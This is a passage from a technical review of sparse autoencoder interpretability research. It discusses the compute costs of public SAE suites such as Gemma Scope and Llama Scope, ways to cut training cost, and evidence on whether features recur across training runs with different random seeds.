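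Reading the stored activations is also a bottleneck. SAEs are shallow, so each training step is short, and a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B can use more than a gibibyte of activations per second. The developers therefore let SAEs at the same site share servers that read the data once for all of them. Because some runs were faster than others, the SAEs were not all trained on the same data or in the same order. The developers thought the gain in efficiency was well worth this, but two SAEs in the collection can differ in their training data as well as their settings.

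Training an autoencoder with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. Gemma 2 9B has 126 combinations of layer and site, so training an autoencoder for each one at five sparsity levels would take the same eight chips about 21 months.

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, write the cost of covering $L$ layers at one site as $A + LT$, where $A$ is the cost of producing the activations and $T$ the cost of training one SAE. For a full suite, the formula becomes

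$$C = A + N\,T, \qquad N = \text{layers} \times \text{sites} \times \text{widths} \times \text{sparsity levels} \times \text{seeds},$$

with $T$ now an average, since wider dictionaries cost more to train.

### A worked example

The following figures are calculated rather than measured. The example subject model has 8 billion weights, 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, roughly like Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE with 131,072 latents on this model has about 1.07 billion weights (2 × 4,096 × 131,072).

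A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because computing gradients adds about four more. Training one SAE on 8 billion tokens therefore takes $6 \times 1.07 \times 10^9 \times 8 \times 10^9$, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$, operations. Running the subject model over the same tokens takes about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$. The activations from one site take up about 66 terabytes at two bytes per number.

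| | One SAE | One SAE at each of 3 sites in 32 layers | The same at 5 sparsity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs to train | 1 | 96 | 480 |
| Running the subject model once | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Training the SAEs | $5.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Storage | 66 TB | 6.3 PB | 6.3 PB |

For a single SAE, running the subject model takes about two and a half times as much compute as training the SAE, though an SAE halfway through the network needs only the first half of the model's pass. For the full suite, running the subject model once takes about 0.5% of the total compute. Without stored or shared activations, the lab would have to run the subject model again for each of the 480 SAEs. This would take $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, more than twice as many as training the SAEs.

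Gemma Scope's published total is consistent with this. By the same calculation, training the 131,072-latent dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B at five sparsity levels took about $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a little under half of the project's total. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes only about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

Smaller groups usually train one SAE at a time and can use far less compute. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips for one SAE on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen team. A second SAE with the same expansion factor and training text took 352 GPU-hours, although its subject model was slightly smaller, so operation counts are a poor guide to running time on a given machine. At the lower figure, covering all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B at one site per layer would take about 3,200 GPU-hours. Groups can also train on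 less data. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) trained SAEs of the size in the worked example on Llama 3.1 8B with 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of the number in that example, using a single GPU for each.

### Open suites after Gemma Scope

Two months after Gemma Scope, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) released 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, partly to spare other researchers from training their own. The set covers four positions in each of the 32 layers, at two widths and one sparsity level. One of the four positions uses transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing their own input. The team did all computation at 16-bit precision, which halves the space each activation takes up.

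Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, each at two sparsity levels, for three sites in every layer. The five models have 188 layers between them, so these dictionaries alone make 188 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 2,256 SAEs, about as many as the whole first suite. The release also has transcoders for every layer, more widths and sparsity levels at four layers of each model, and versions of everything for the chat-tuned models.

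The developers saved compute by reusing trained weights. For the chat models, they continued training the base-model SAEs on chat data. They also used single-layer SAEs to initialize autoencoders that span several layers. In one of these, the decoder directions were still close to their starting values after training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer features were good approximations to what the larger autoencoder needed. But because the larger autoencoder started from those features, a match between the two is weak evidence that a feature is real.

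The Qwen team's suite, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion weights, but only the residual stream. Each layer has two autoencoders, for a total of 544 by the layer counts in its release table. The team used OpenAI's auxiliary loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of the autoencoders. Its description of the training doesn't include token counts or compute.

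| Suite | Subject models | Sites per layer | Dictionaries per site | Repeat seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 3 | about 10 | none |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 4, with transcoders | 2 | none |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes | 4, with transcoders | 4 (8 for transcoders) | some, at four layers per model |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen models | 1 | 2 | none |

The table counts only what each suite has at every layer, apart from the seeds.

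### Cheaper training steps

The simplest way to save compute is to skip multiplications by zero. One SAE training step has six large computations: the encoder's forward pass, the decoder's forward pass, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the latent activations and the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input. If no zeros are skipped, each takes about $2nd$ operations per token, for $n$ latents and activation vectors of $d$ numbers. Together they take about $12nd$ operations, or six per weight, as in the worked example.

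Because so few latents are active on a token, five of the six computations consist almost entirely of zeros. The exception is the encoder's forward pass, which has to score every latent. OpenAI's code skips the zeros in the other five using low-level GPU routines called sparse kernels, and Gao and colleagues put the maximum theoretical reduction in compute at sixfold. In the worked example, that would bring one SAE down to about $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The resulting dictionary is the same as with the naive method.

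Sparse kernels help even more with autoencoders that span several layers. In some of these designs, a latent in one layer can contribute to the reconstruction of every later layer, so the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used a variant of OpenAI's kernels to make this growth roughly linear, although the number of weights still grew quadratically.

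*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) also reduces the compute needed for the encoder's forward pass by dividing the dictionary into smaller "expert" SAEs. A small routing network picks one expert for each activation vector, and the encoder computes only that expert's latents. With 64 experts, the encoder needs about a sixty-fourth of the compute. On the residual stream of GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of a TopK autoencoder with about a tenth of the compute.

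Switch SAEs were less accurate than TopK autoencoders with the same number of latents, though the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew. Mudide and colleagues suspected that this was because different experts learned the same features. If the router sends French recipes and French legal documents to different experts, for example, each expert has to learn its own feature for French text. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of decoder columns had a near-copy in the same dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with almost none in TopK autoencoders. Switch SAEs also did worse on the outputs of attention and MLP layers, which are two of the three sites in Gemma Scope. Duplicates would also complicate a comparison of seeds, because one-to-one matching leaves the extra copies unmatched unless the other run duplicated the same features.

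Another method avoids training a separate autoencoder for each sparsity level. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) introduces HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary to reconstruct each activation at every sparsity level, from its largest latent alone up to its $k$ largest. The user can choose the level after training. Computing the loss at only every eighth level worked as well as using all of them, and a training step took almost the same time as for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. For a suite with five sparsity levels, this could cut the number of training runs by 80%.

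### Sharing one dictionary between layers

Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and one dictionary might work for several of them. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer. Its reconstructions were comparable to those of separate SAEs, and it produced one list of features for the whole model. But training it took about as much compute as training one SAE for each layer on the same number of tokens, because it treats each layer's activation vector as a separate training example. For a model with 24 layers, it processes 24 vectors per token, the same total as 24 separate SAEs.

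Ghilardi and colleagues saved compute by using fewer training examples. They grouped layers whose activations point in similar directions and trained one SAE per group. For each token, they used the activation vector from one randomly chosen layer in the group. An SAE for four layers therefore trained on a billion vectors, as many as an SAE for one layer, with about 250 million from each layer. With $G$ groups, the total compute falls from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$. In the worked example, replacing 32 residual-stream SAEs with 16 shared ones would save 46% rather than half, because running the subject model takes the same compute either way.

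On three Pythia models, the largest with a billion weights, grouping layers reduced training compute by up to 50%, with slightly worse reconstruction and similar interpretability. Ghilardi and colleagues also compared grouping with using the same reduced compute to train a smaller SAE for every layer. The grouped SAEs left 3 to 6% less variance unexplained and damaged the models' predictions 16 to 21% less. The method for choosing the groups seems to matter less than the grouping itself. On the smallest model, dividing the layers into evenly spaced groups damaged predictions less than grouping them by similarity.

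These studies mostly judged the dictionaries that took less compute to train by reconstruction, predictions and interpretability. None of these measures shows whether training with a second seed would produce the same features.

### Why most features come from one seed

The number of seeds multiplies $N$ in the compute formula, just as the number of sites or widths does. In a full suite, where $NT$ accounts for almost all of the compute, a second seed for every dictionary nearly doubles the total. Using that compute for another sparsity level or another model gives users something new, while a second seed gives them another dictionary of the same kind. The second dictionary also has a new set of latents to label, and Ghilardi and colleagues note that labelling can cost thousands of dollars even when a language model writes the explanations. A second version of every dictionary would also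 work against the hope of He and colleagues that their suite would become a "common language" for researchers.

The lack of repeated runs was more a matter of priorities than of compute. Repeating a single configuration adds one run to a suite of hundreds or thousands, and Gemma Scope could have dropped one of its five sparsity levels and used the compute for a second seed at another. Gemma Scope 2 does include extra seeds at the four selected layers of each model, but only for one of up to twelve combinations of width and sparsity level.

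Outsiders have a harder time filling the gap. Once the developers have deleted the stored activations, repeating one SAE means running the subject model again, which takes about three and a half times as much compute in the worked example. Getting the same training text is also difficult. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries on text like that used to train its own models, and the Qwen team used in-house data. Without the same text, an outsider cannot change only the seed, so any difference between the new dictionary and the published one could also come from the data.

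For these reasons, someone who finds an interesting latent in a public dictionary usually cannot check whether another run would have found it too. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduces the second suite, recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 latents at medium sparsity for most people who want features connected to a model's behaviour. A user who follows that advice will normally look at a dictionary from only one run.

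Researchers more often repeat training with different seeds when each run takes little compute. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) studied how a model's features change during training. It used crosscoders, which in this study were autoencoders that jointly reconstruct activations from several versions of the model. They had 16,384 latents and took only 6 to 12 hours to train on one GPU, and all of them were trained with three seeds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used both public SAEs and its own, and trained each of its own configurations with six seeds.

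## Nine autoencoders on Pythia, differing only in the random seed

Until early 2025, the published evidence suggested that SAEs change little from one seed to the next. This evidence came mainly from two studies of L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 small.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* examined the residual stream at layer 6 most closely. The dictionary there started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still alive after roughly 400 million tokens of training. Its features were similar to those from a second seed, as measured by the closest decoder direction for each latent. The second seed changed both the starting weights and the training text, so this was a harder test than changing the weights alone.

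The same study found an early sign that agreement between seeds depends on the training objective. It introduced "end-to-end" SAEs, whose outputs replace the subject model's activations and are trained to keep its predictions unchanged rather than to match the original activations. End-to-end SAEs from different seeds had quite different features, apparently because many dictionaries can lead to the same predictions through different activations in the later layers. When the loss also penalised errors in those later activations, SAEs from different seeds again learned similar features.

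Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of the same model. When they compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a decoder match with a cosine above 0.7, so the features looked stable at a fixed size. They still argued against a canonical list of features, because larger dictionaries had latents that smaller ones lacked and many latents were compounds of simpler ones.

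### Two runs that share 42% of their features

Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested a different kind of autoencoder and got a much lower figure. They released their study in January 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

Their main subject model was Pythia 160M, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the model's sixth MLP, where each activation vector has 768 numbers. Every run used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in batches of about 65,000 tokens, for roughly 122,000 training steps. The batches were the same, in the same order, so the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

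Two such runs shared 42% of their features, counting only latents that pass both the encoder and the decoder test. Paulo and Belrose wrote in the January version of their paper that close to 60% of learned features might therefore depend on the seed.

The matched similarities form two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. The average similarity was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and 0.33 for those that had different partners. The clusters make a cutoff of 0.7 less arbitrary than it would be if the similarities were spread evenly. But with an average of 0.72, a fair number of the latents with the same partner in both matchings must still fall below the cutoff.

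An earlier EleutherAI blog post on the same experiments used a looser rule that would count those latents as matched. It required only that the two matchings give a latent the same partner, regardless of cosine similarity. Even under this rule, more than 30% of latents were unmatched for dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Pythia.

For two runs with 32,768 latents on the same MLP, the blog post gives 53%, while both versions of the paper give 42%. Neither text explains the difference. One possible reason is that the post's plots average a latent's encoder and decoder similarities, while the paper requires 0.7 for each. A latent with similarities of 0.8 and 0.65 would pass on the average but fail the paper's rule. This is only a guess, because the post states the same rule as the paper.

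### Seven more runs

Comparing two runs can't show whether a latent unmatched between them would also be missing from other runs. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs, again changing only the seed, and matched all 36 pairs among the nine. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this figure is surprising. Suppose every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run. The chance of missing in one run would be 0.58, and the chance of missing in all eight would be

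$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013.$$

If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other eight runs, the rate measured for a pair, only 1.3% of a run's latents, or about 420, would remain unmatched. The observed share is 35%, or about 11,500. A uniform chance would have to be about 12% per run, far below the measured 42%, to leave that many unmatched.

The assumption that fails is that all latents have the same chance. Write $p_i$ for the chance that latent $i$ of the base run has a match in a new run. The seeds are independent, so once the base run is fixed, a match in one new run does not make a match in another any more or less likely for the same latent. With $n$ latents, the two measurements become

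$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \approx 0.58, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^8 \approx 0.35.$$

If all the $p_i$ were equal, the second average would be the eighth power of the first. It is 27 times larger than that, so some latents must be much more likely to recur than others. At least a fifth of the latents must have less than a 20% chance of a match per run. If fewer did, the second average could not reach 35%, because a latent with a chance of 20% or more has at most a 17% chance of going unmatched in all eight runs ($0.8^8 \approx 0.17$).

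Paulo and Belrose describe a slow decline in the unmatched share as they add seeds, which suggests that the chance of recurring varies gradually across latents and is close to zero for many. The simplest pattern that fits has only two groups, with 35% of latents never recurring and 65% recurring about two times in three, but the unmatched share would then fall quickly from 58% to 43% with a third run and 38% with a fourth before leveling off.

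They also found that a power law fitted the decline significantly better with a constant term. Taken literally, the constant means that some latents would have no counterpart in any other run, however many runs were trained. That is a long extrapolation from nine runs, especially since every point on the curve reuses the same nine SAEs. Some very rare matches might also appear only after dozens of runs.

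The nine runs contain about 100,000 latents with no counterpart in any other run (9 × 11,500), three times the size of a single dictionary. These may not all be different concepts, because a latent counts as unmatched even if its best match has a cosine of 0.65. Still, a list of the model's features drawn from one run would miss most of the features that only one other run found.

### Larger dictionaries agree less

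Paulo and Belrose varied the training settings on Pythia one at a time. Overlap between seeds fell with more latents and with a higher $k$, the number of active latents per token. It rose with longer training.

The fall in overlap as dictionaries grow weakens the hope that a large enough SAE would find the complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose write that SAEs seem to "diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". However, the larger dictionaries trained on the same 8 billion tokens as the smaller ones. By the trend OpenAI measured on GPT-2 small, a dictionary with four times as many latents needs about 2.3 times as many tokens to converge, so the larger dictionaries were probably further from convergence. Since longer training raises overlap, too little training may explain some of the apparent effect of size.

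The largest subject model was Llama 3 8B, which has about 50 times as many weights as Pythia 160M. Two TopK autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on one of its MLPs, shared only 30% of their features. The subject model, the training text and the number of latents all differ from the Pythia runs, so we can't tell which of them lowered the overlap. But the result shows that the problem is not confined to very small language models.

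Testing much larger dictionaries this way is impractical. EleutherAI's blog post reports that the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory at 131,072 latents. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 256 times as many latents, so the same software would take about 15,000 years. Nearest-neighbour matching would be a much faster substitute.

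The 42% is harder to compare with other results because overlap depends on $k$, and the paper doesn't state which $k$ the main runs used. EleutherAI's *sae_overlap*, the collection of trained SAEs released with the study, includes a Pythia dictionary of this size labelled $k = 128$. If the main runs also used 128, a sparser setting such as 32 would probably have given a higher overlap.

The SAE's position in the model had a less consistent effect. On Pythia, overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. SAEs trained on MLP outputs overlapped more than those trained on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, but not in Pythia.

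The comparison of designs bears most directly on the earlier GPT-2 results. Paulo and Belrose trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2, including standard L1 autoencoders and Gated SAEs, a variant that separates the decision to activate a latent from the strength of its activation. Both kinds, trained with an L1 penalty, agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders, even at similar sparsity. (The ranking is in dispute, notably in work by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*.)

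This suggests that the earlier reports of high overlap were correct for the SAEs they examined but don't apply to TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also point out that the earlier dictionaries were smaller. This seems a weaker explanation, because the layer-6 dictionary in the end-to-end study had about 26,000 live latents, not far below 32,768, and Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries up to three times that size. The earlier studies also compared only decoder directions, which makes a match somewhat easier to find.

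### Rare latents and frequent ones

To see which latents recur across runs, Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent in one of the nine SAEs activated over 10 million tokens. The most active latents had counterparts in all eight other runs, and the least active had none.

One plausible reason is that rarer latents get fewer updates. A latent that activates on one token in a thousand is active about 65 times in an average batch, so it gets a gradient from the reconstruction loss at nearly every step. A latent that activates on one token in a million is active only about 8,000 times in the whole run, so it has far fewer chances to move away from its random starting direction. This would also explain why longer training raises the overlap.

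But overlap does not rise steadily with frequency. Over part of the range, frequency falls as similarity rises. Many unmatched latents were active more often, on average, than latents with a match in every run. Because these unmatched latents fire often, too few training updates can't explain why they have no match.

EleutherAI's blog post attributed them to feature splitting and absorption. In splitting, a broad latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in another. In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words starting with L may fail to activate on "lion" because the latent for "lion" already carries that information. If each seed produces its own pattern of absorptions, two runs could learn different latents for the same common material.

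By the time of the paper, Paulo and Belrose thought absorption was probably not the main cause. Absorption becomes more common when fewer latents are active per token and when training lasts longer, but both changes make seeds agree more. Only the third trend fits absorption as the cause, since increasing the number of latents worsens both absorption and disagreement. They also tested for absorption directly and found none in their MLP autoencoders. This result is weak because researchers had mostly used the test on the residual stream, and it may not detect absorption in MLP outputs.

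### Many unmatched latents have clear meanings

If the unmatched latents were all meaningless, the disagreement between runs would matter much less, because a researcher could discard them and keep the shared ones. To check this, Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, write a short explanation of each latent in two runs, based on 40 examples of text that activated the latent.

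They then tested how well each explanation predicts the latent's behaviour. In the detection test, the language model gets only the explanation and 200 new sequences, half of which activate the latent, and must identify which ones do. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8.

Latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average. Most latents with a poor match had low or average scores, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run scored well. These pairs come from the examples in the paper, with the descriptions shortened:

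| Cosine similarity | Latent in the first run | Score | Partner in the second run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Country abbreviations in US Supreme Court citations | 0.865 | Characters inside longer words, often not in English | 0.56 |
| 0.27 | "The" and other common words in legal text | 0.91 | Punctuation and short connecting words | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers | 0.95 | Percent signs after numbers | 0.97 |
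| 0.97 | Adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes" | 0.94 | Adverbs such as "often" and "frequently" | 0.99 |

Paulo and Belrose chose the unmatched pairs for their high score in the first run and low score in the second. The examples therefore show that a latent with a clear meaning can lack a counterpart, but not how common this is.

They also don't show that the second run has no information about Supreme Court citations. One-to-one matching gives every latent a partner, and the partner in the first row is probably just a latent left over after the algorithm made the better matches. Its similarity of 0.10 is lower than the roughly 0.15 expected for the nearest of 32,768 random directions. The second run might represent the same citations with two latents, one for legal citations and one for country names. A third unmatched example in the paper is about places and institutions in legal citations,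 so all three come from legal text. Perhaps the first run divided that kind of text more finely than the second, or just differently.

In either case, someone using a single SAE may find a latent that looks clear and specific but would not appear in a run with a different seed. A high interpretability score does not rule this out, because it only measures whether an explanation predicts when the latent activates.

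### Local optima and what they leave unexplained

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE loss being nonconvex. The loss has many local optima, which are sets of weights that no small change can improve. Different starting weights can lead training to different optima and so to different dictionaries.

The 2026 version adds that the TopK rule is discontinuous. With $k = 32$, a latent that falls from 32nd place to 33rd goes straight from a positive activation to zero. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this may make the nonconvexity worse and may explain why TopK autoencoders depend more on the seed than L1 autoencoders.

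The nonconvexity of the loss does not by itself explain the 42% overlap. The lack of any inherent order among latents is enough to make the loss nonconvex. Shuffling the latents of a trained SAE gives a second set of weights with exactly the same loss. If the loss were convex, the average of the two sets would do at least as well, but averaging would blend unrelated latents and usually reconstruct badly. Hungarian matching would pair every latent in the shuffled copy with its original, so an overlap of 42% means that the optima differ in more than their order. Nonconvexity does not predict how much they differ. L1 autoencoders also have a nonconvex loss, yet in the earlier work they agreed on over 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose write that one might have expected more overlap between local optima than they found.

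Overlap between runs also rises with training time, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from runs that have not finished converging. If two runs had already settled into different optima, more training would not bring them closer together.

It is also unclear whether better training would make the runs agree. It would if there is one best dictionary that ordinary training usually misses. But many different dictionaries may reconstruct the activations equally well, and then even perfect optimisation would leave the choice to chance. Paulo and Belrose mention that this could happen if some features are not single directions. Days of the week, for example, may lie on a circle in activation space, and two SAEs could cover that circle with different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues later developed a related explanation, in which runs recover the same small subspace but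 divide it into different latents.

If the starting weights influence which optimum a run reaches, runs with the same starting weights should agree more than runs with different ones. The Gemma Scope SAEs reportedly all started from one seed, so a match between two of them at different layers is weaker evidence that the subject model has the same feature at both layers. Retraining one of the two with a new seed would show how much of the agreement remains.

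## Three runs that agree at 0.80: the case that consistency can be reached

In May 2025, four months after Paulo and Belrose released their study, Song and colleagues, a group based at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that autoencoders trained from different seeds can agree much more closely. They trained three TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M and measured an average PW-MCC of about 0.80, with nothing added to the training to make the runs agree. A revised version of their paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

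They want researchers to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Labelling latents takes a lot of work, and people can reuse the labels after retraining only if the same features come back. The case that consistency is achievable rests on a theorem, experiments with synthetic data, and the Pythia runs.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Let $A$ be a dictionary with $n$ columns, and let $z$ be a code, a list of $n$ activations of which at most $k$ are non-zero. The vector $Az$ is then a sum of at most $k$ columns. The dictionary meets the spark condition at level $k$ if different codes always give different vectors:

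$$Az = Az' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } z, z' \text{ with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

The name comes from the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent (one of them is a weighted sum of the others). The condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. For example, three different directions in a plane have a spark of 3, so they meet the condition only for $k = 1$. If a point lies on one of the three lines, we can tell which direction produced it. With $k = 2$, any two of the directions can produce any point in the plane, so we can't tell which two did.

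In $d$ dimensions any $d + 1$ columns are linearly dependent, so $k$ can be at most $d/2$. Below that limit, randomly chosen directions almost always meet the condition. Pythia 160M has 768 dimensions, which puts the limit at 384, and the best TopK runs used $k = 20$.

Song and colleagues combine the spark condition with a 2015 theorem by Hillar and Sommer. For any $n$ and $k$ there is a finite list of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes with a useful property. Take data generated from these codes by a dictionary $A$ that meets the spark condition. If another dictionary $A'$ of the same size also meets it and reproduces the data exactly, using at most $k$ columns per example, then

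$$A' = A\,P\,D,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. The two dictionaries are the same apart from order and scale, and their PW-MCC is 1. In other words, the dictionary is identifiable.

The theorem works because combinations of features overlap. With $k = 2$, examples that combine features 1 and 2 fill one plane, and examples that combine features 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. With many planes and only $n$ columns, there aren't enough columns to give each plane its own, so the columns have to lie along the lines where planes meet.

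### Do real activations meet the conditions?

In the 2025 version, Song and colleagues argued that TopK training pushes an autoencoder towards the conditions of the theorem. They derived the spark condition from what they call the round-trip property, which holds when decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code. If the spark condition fails, two different codes $z$ and $z'$ decode to the same vector. The encoder assigns only one code to that vector, but the round-trip property requires it to return both.

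However, an SAE with more latents than dimensions can't have this property exactly once $k$ is 2 or more. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both active. Leaving out biases, which don't help, the score of latent $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot (z_i a_i + z_j a_j),$$

where $w_i$ is its encoder row and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are decoder columns. For this to equal $z_i$ whatever the value of $z_j$, the row $w_i$ must be perpendicular to $a_j$. The same applies to every pair of latents, so $W_{\text{enc}}A$ would have to be the $n \times n$ identity matrix. That matrix has rank $n$, and a product that passes through $d$ dimensions has rank at most $d$. The obstacle is the interference that comes with superposition.

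The 2026 version requires only an approximate round trip, but the proof covers the exact case. This gap matters less than it might because almost any dictionary meets the spark condition. The practical worry is that amortized inference, in which an encoder computes its code in a single pass, can miss the best sparse code even when the dictionary contains the right directions. Sun et al. (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose grouping latents as a compromise between a single pass and a compute-intensive separate optimization for every input.

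The requirements on the data are harder to meet. A TopK autoencoder always produces a code with at most $k$ active latents, but the theorem requires the activations themselves to be sums of at most $k$ features. There is no obvious reason why every token should involve 20 concepts or fewer. BatchTopK autoencoders can use a different number of latents for each token, and the number they use varies widely.

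Reconstruction is also inexact. The TopK autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 left 10 to 14% of the variance unexplained. Runs may still disagree after the error stops falling. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. The similarity ended at 0.73, about 2.4 times the score of random dictionaries.

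The last requirement is enough variety in the data. For 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, the theorem's list contains about $10^{133}$ codes, while the Pythia runs used 500 million tokens. Covering the whole list guarantees uniqueness, but fewer codes may be enough. In the smallest synthetic test below, 50,000 examples gave near-perfect recovery, although the list would have 940,800 codes. Variety may still be a problem in language, where some concepts nearly always occur together and the data may contain too few examples of one without the other. Song and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version that nobody can verify this requirement from a finite sample. They treat high agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee. Their theory also covers only TopK autoencoders, and they expect extending it to L1 or Gated autoencoders to require new techniques.

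### Synthetic data with too many or too few latents

Song and colleagues tested the theory on data with known features. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and made each of 50,000 examples by adding three of them with random weights. They then trained autoencoders with 16 latents, setting $k$ to the correct value of 3 for the TopK ones, and compared the learned dictionary with the true one using the PW-MCC formula. TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 and L1 autoencoders 0.63. Agreement between five seeds tracked agreement with the true dictionary during training and ended at a similar level. This match is the main argument for using PW-MCC on language models, where no one knows the true features.

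The L1 score is worse than it looks. In so few dimensions, unrelated directions are often fairly similar, and by a rough estimate two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6. The L1 autoencoders therefore recovered almost nothing by this measure. (Their score had peaked at 0.72 earlier in training.)

The test may also have favoured TopK. The random weights were negative half the time, and an L1 autoencoder can't have negative activations, so it needs two latents to represent a feature with both signs. The TopK encoder in the paper's proof keeps the sign of each score. If the TopK autoencoders in this test used the same encoder, part of their advantage came from keeping the sign rather than from the sparsity rule.

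Two further tests used $k = 8$ and gave TopK autoencoders the wrong number of latents.

| True features | Latents | Agreement with the truth | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | similar |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An autoencoder with twice as many latents as there are features can learn several slightly different versions of one feature. Each version matches the true feature well, but different runs learn different versions. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity.

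Part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77 arises because the two scores average over different sets of latents. Agreement with the truth averages over the 80 best-matched latents, one for each true feature, while agreement between runs averages over all 160. If those 80 latents matched between runs at an average of 0.95 and the other 80 at 0.59, the overall score would be 0.77. So the two runs may agree well on the true features and differ mostly in their surplus latents.

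With too few latents, both scores fall because the dictionary can't hold every feature. Song and colleagues think this applies to real SAEs, since a language model probably represents far more concepts than a typical dictionary has latents.

Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) can also improve without the dictionaries recovering the true features any better. In a variant of the third test, Song and colleagues sorted the 800 features into groups and built each example from a single group. As the number of groups rose from 1 to 100, agreement between runs rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while agreement with the true features stayed at about 0.74.

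They also varied $k$ on data with eight active features per example. Recovery was best at $k = 8$ and fell quickly as $k$ decreased from there but slowly as it increased, so they advise choosing a $k$ that is slightly too high rather than too low. The theorem can't explain this peak because the data had only 8 dimensions, which makes the spark condition impossible for any $k$ above 4.

### Why rare concepts suffer most

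In the tests so far, every feature was equally common. Word frequencies in real text are very uneven, and the frequencies of concepts probably are too. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing 800 features into ten groups of 80 and making the frequency of each group inversely proportional to its rank. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 80 latents and counted how many latents matched each group. If $p_i$ is the frequency of group $i$, its number of latents was roughly

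$$D_i = 80 \cdot \frac{p_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.4.$$

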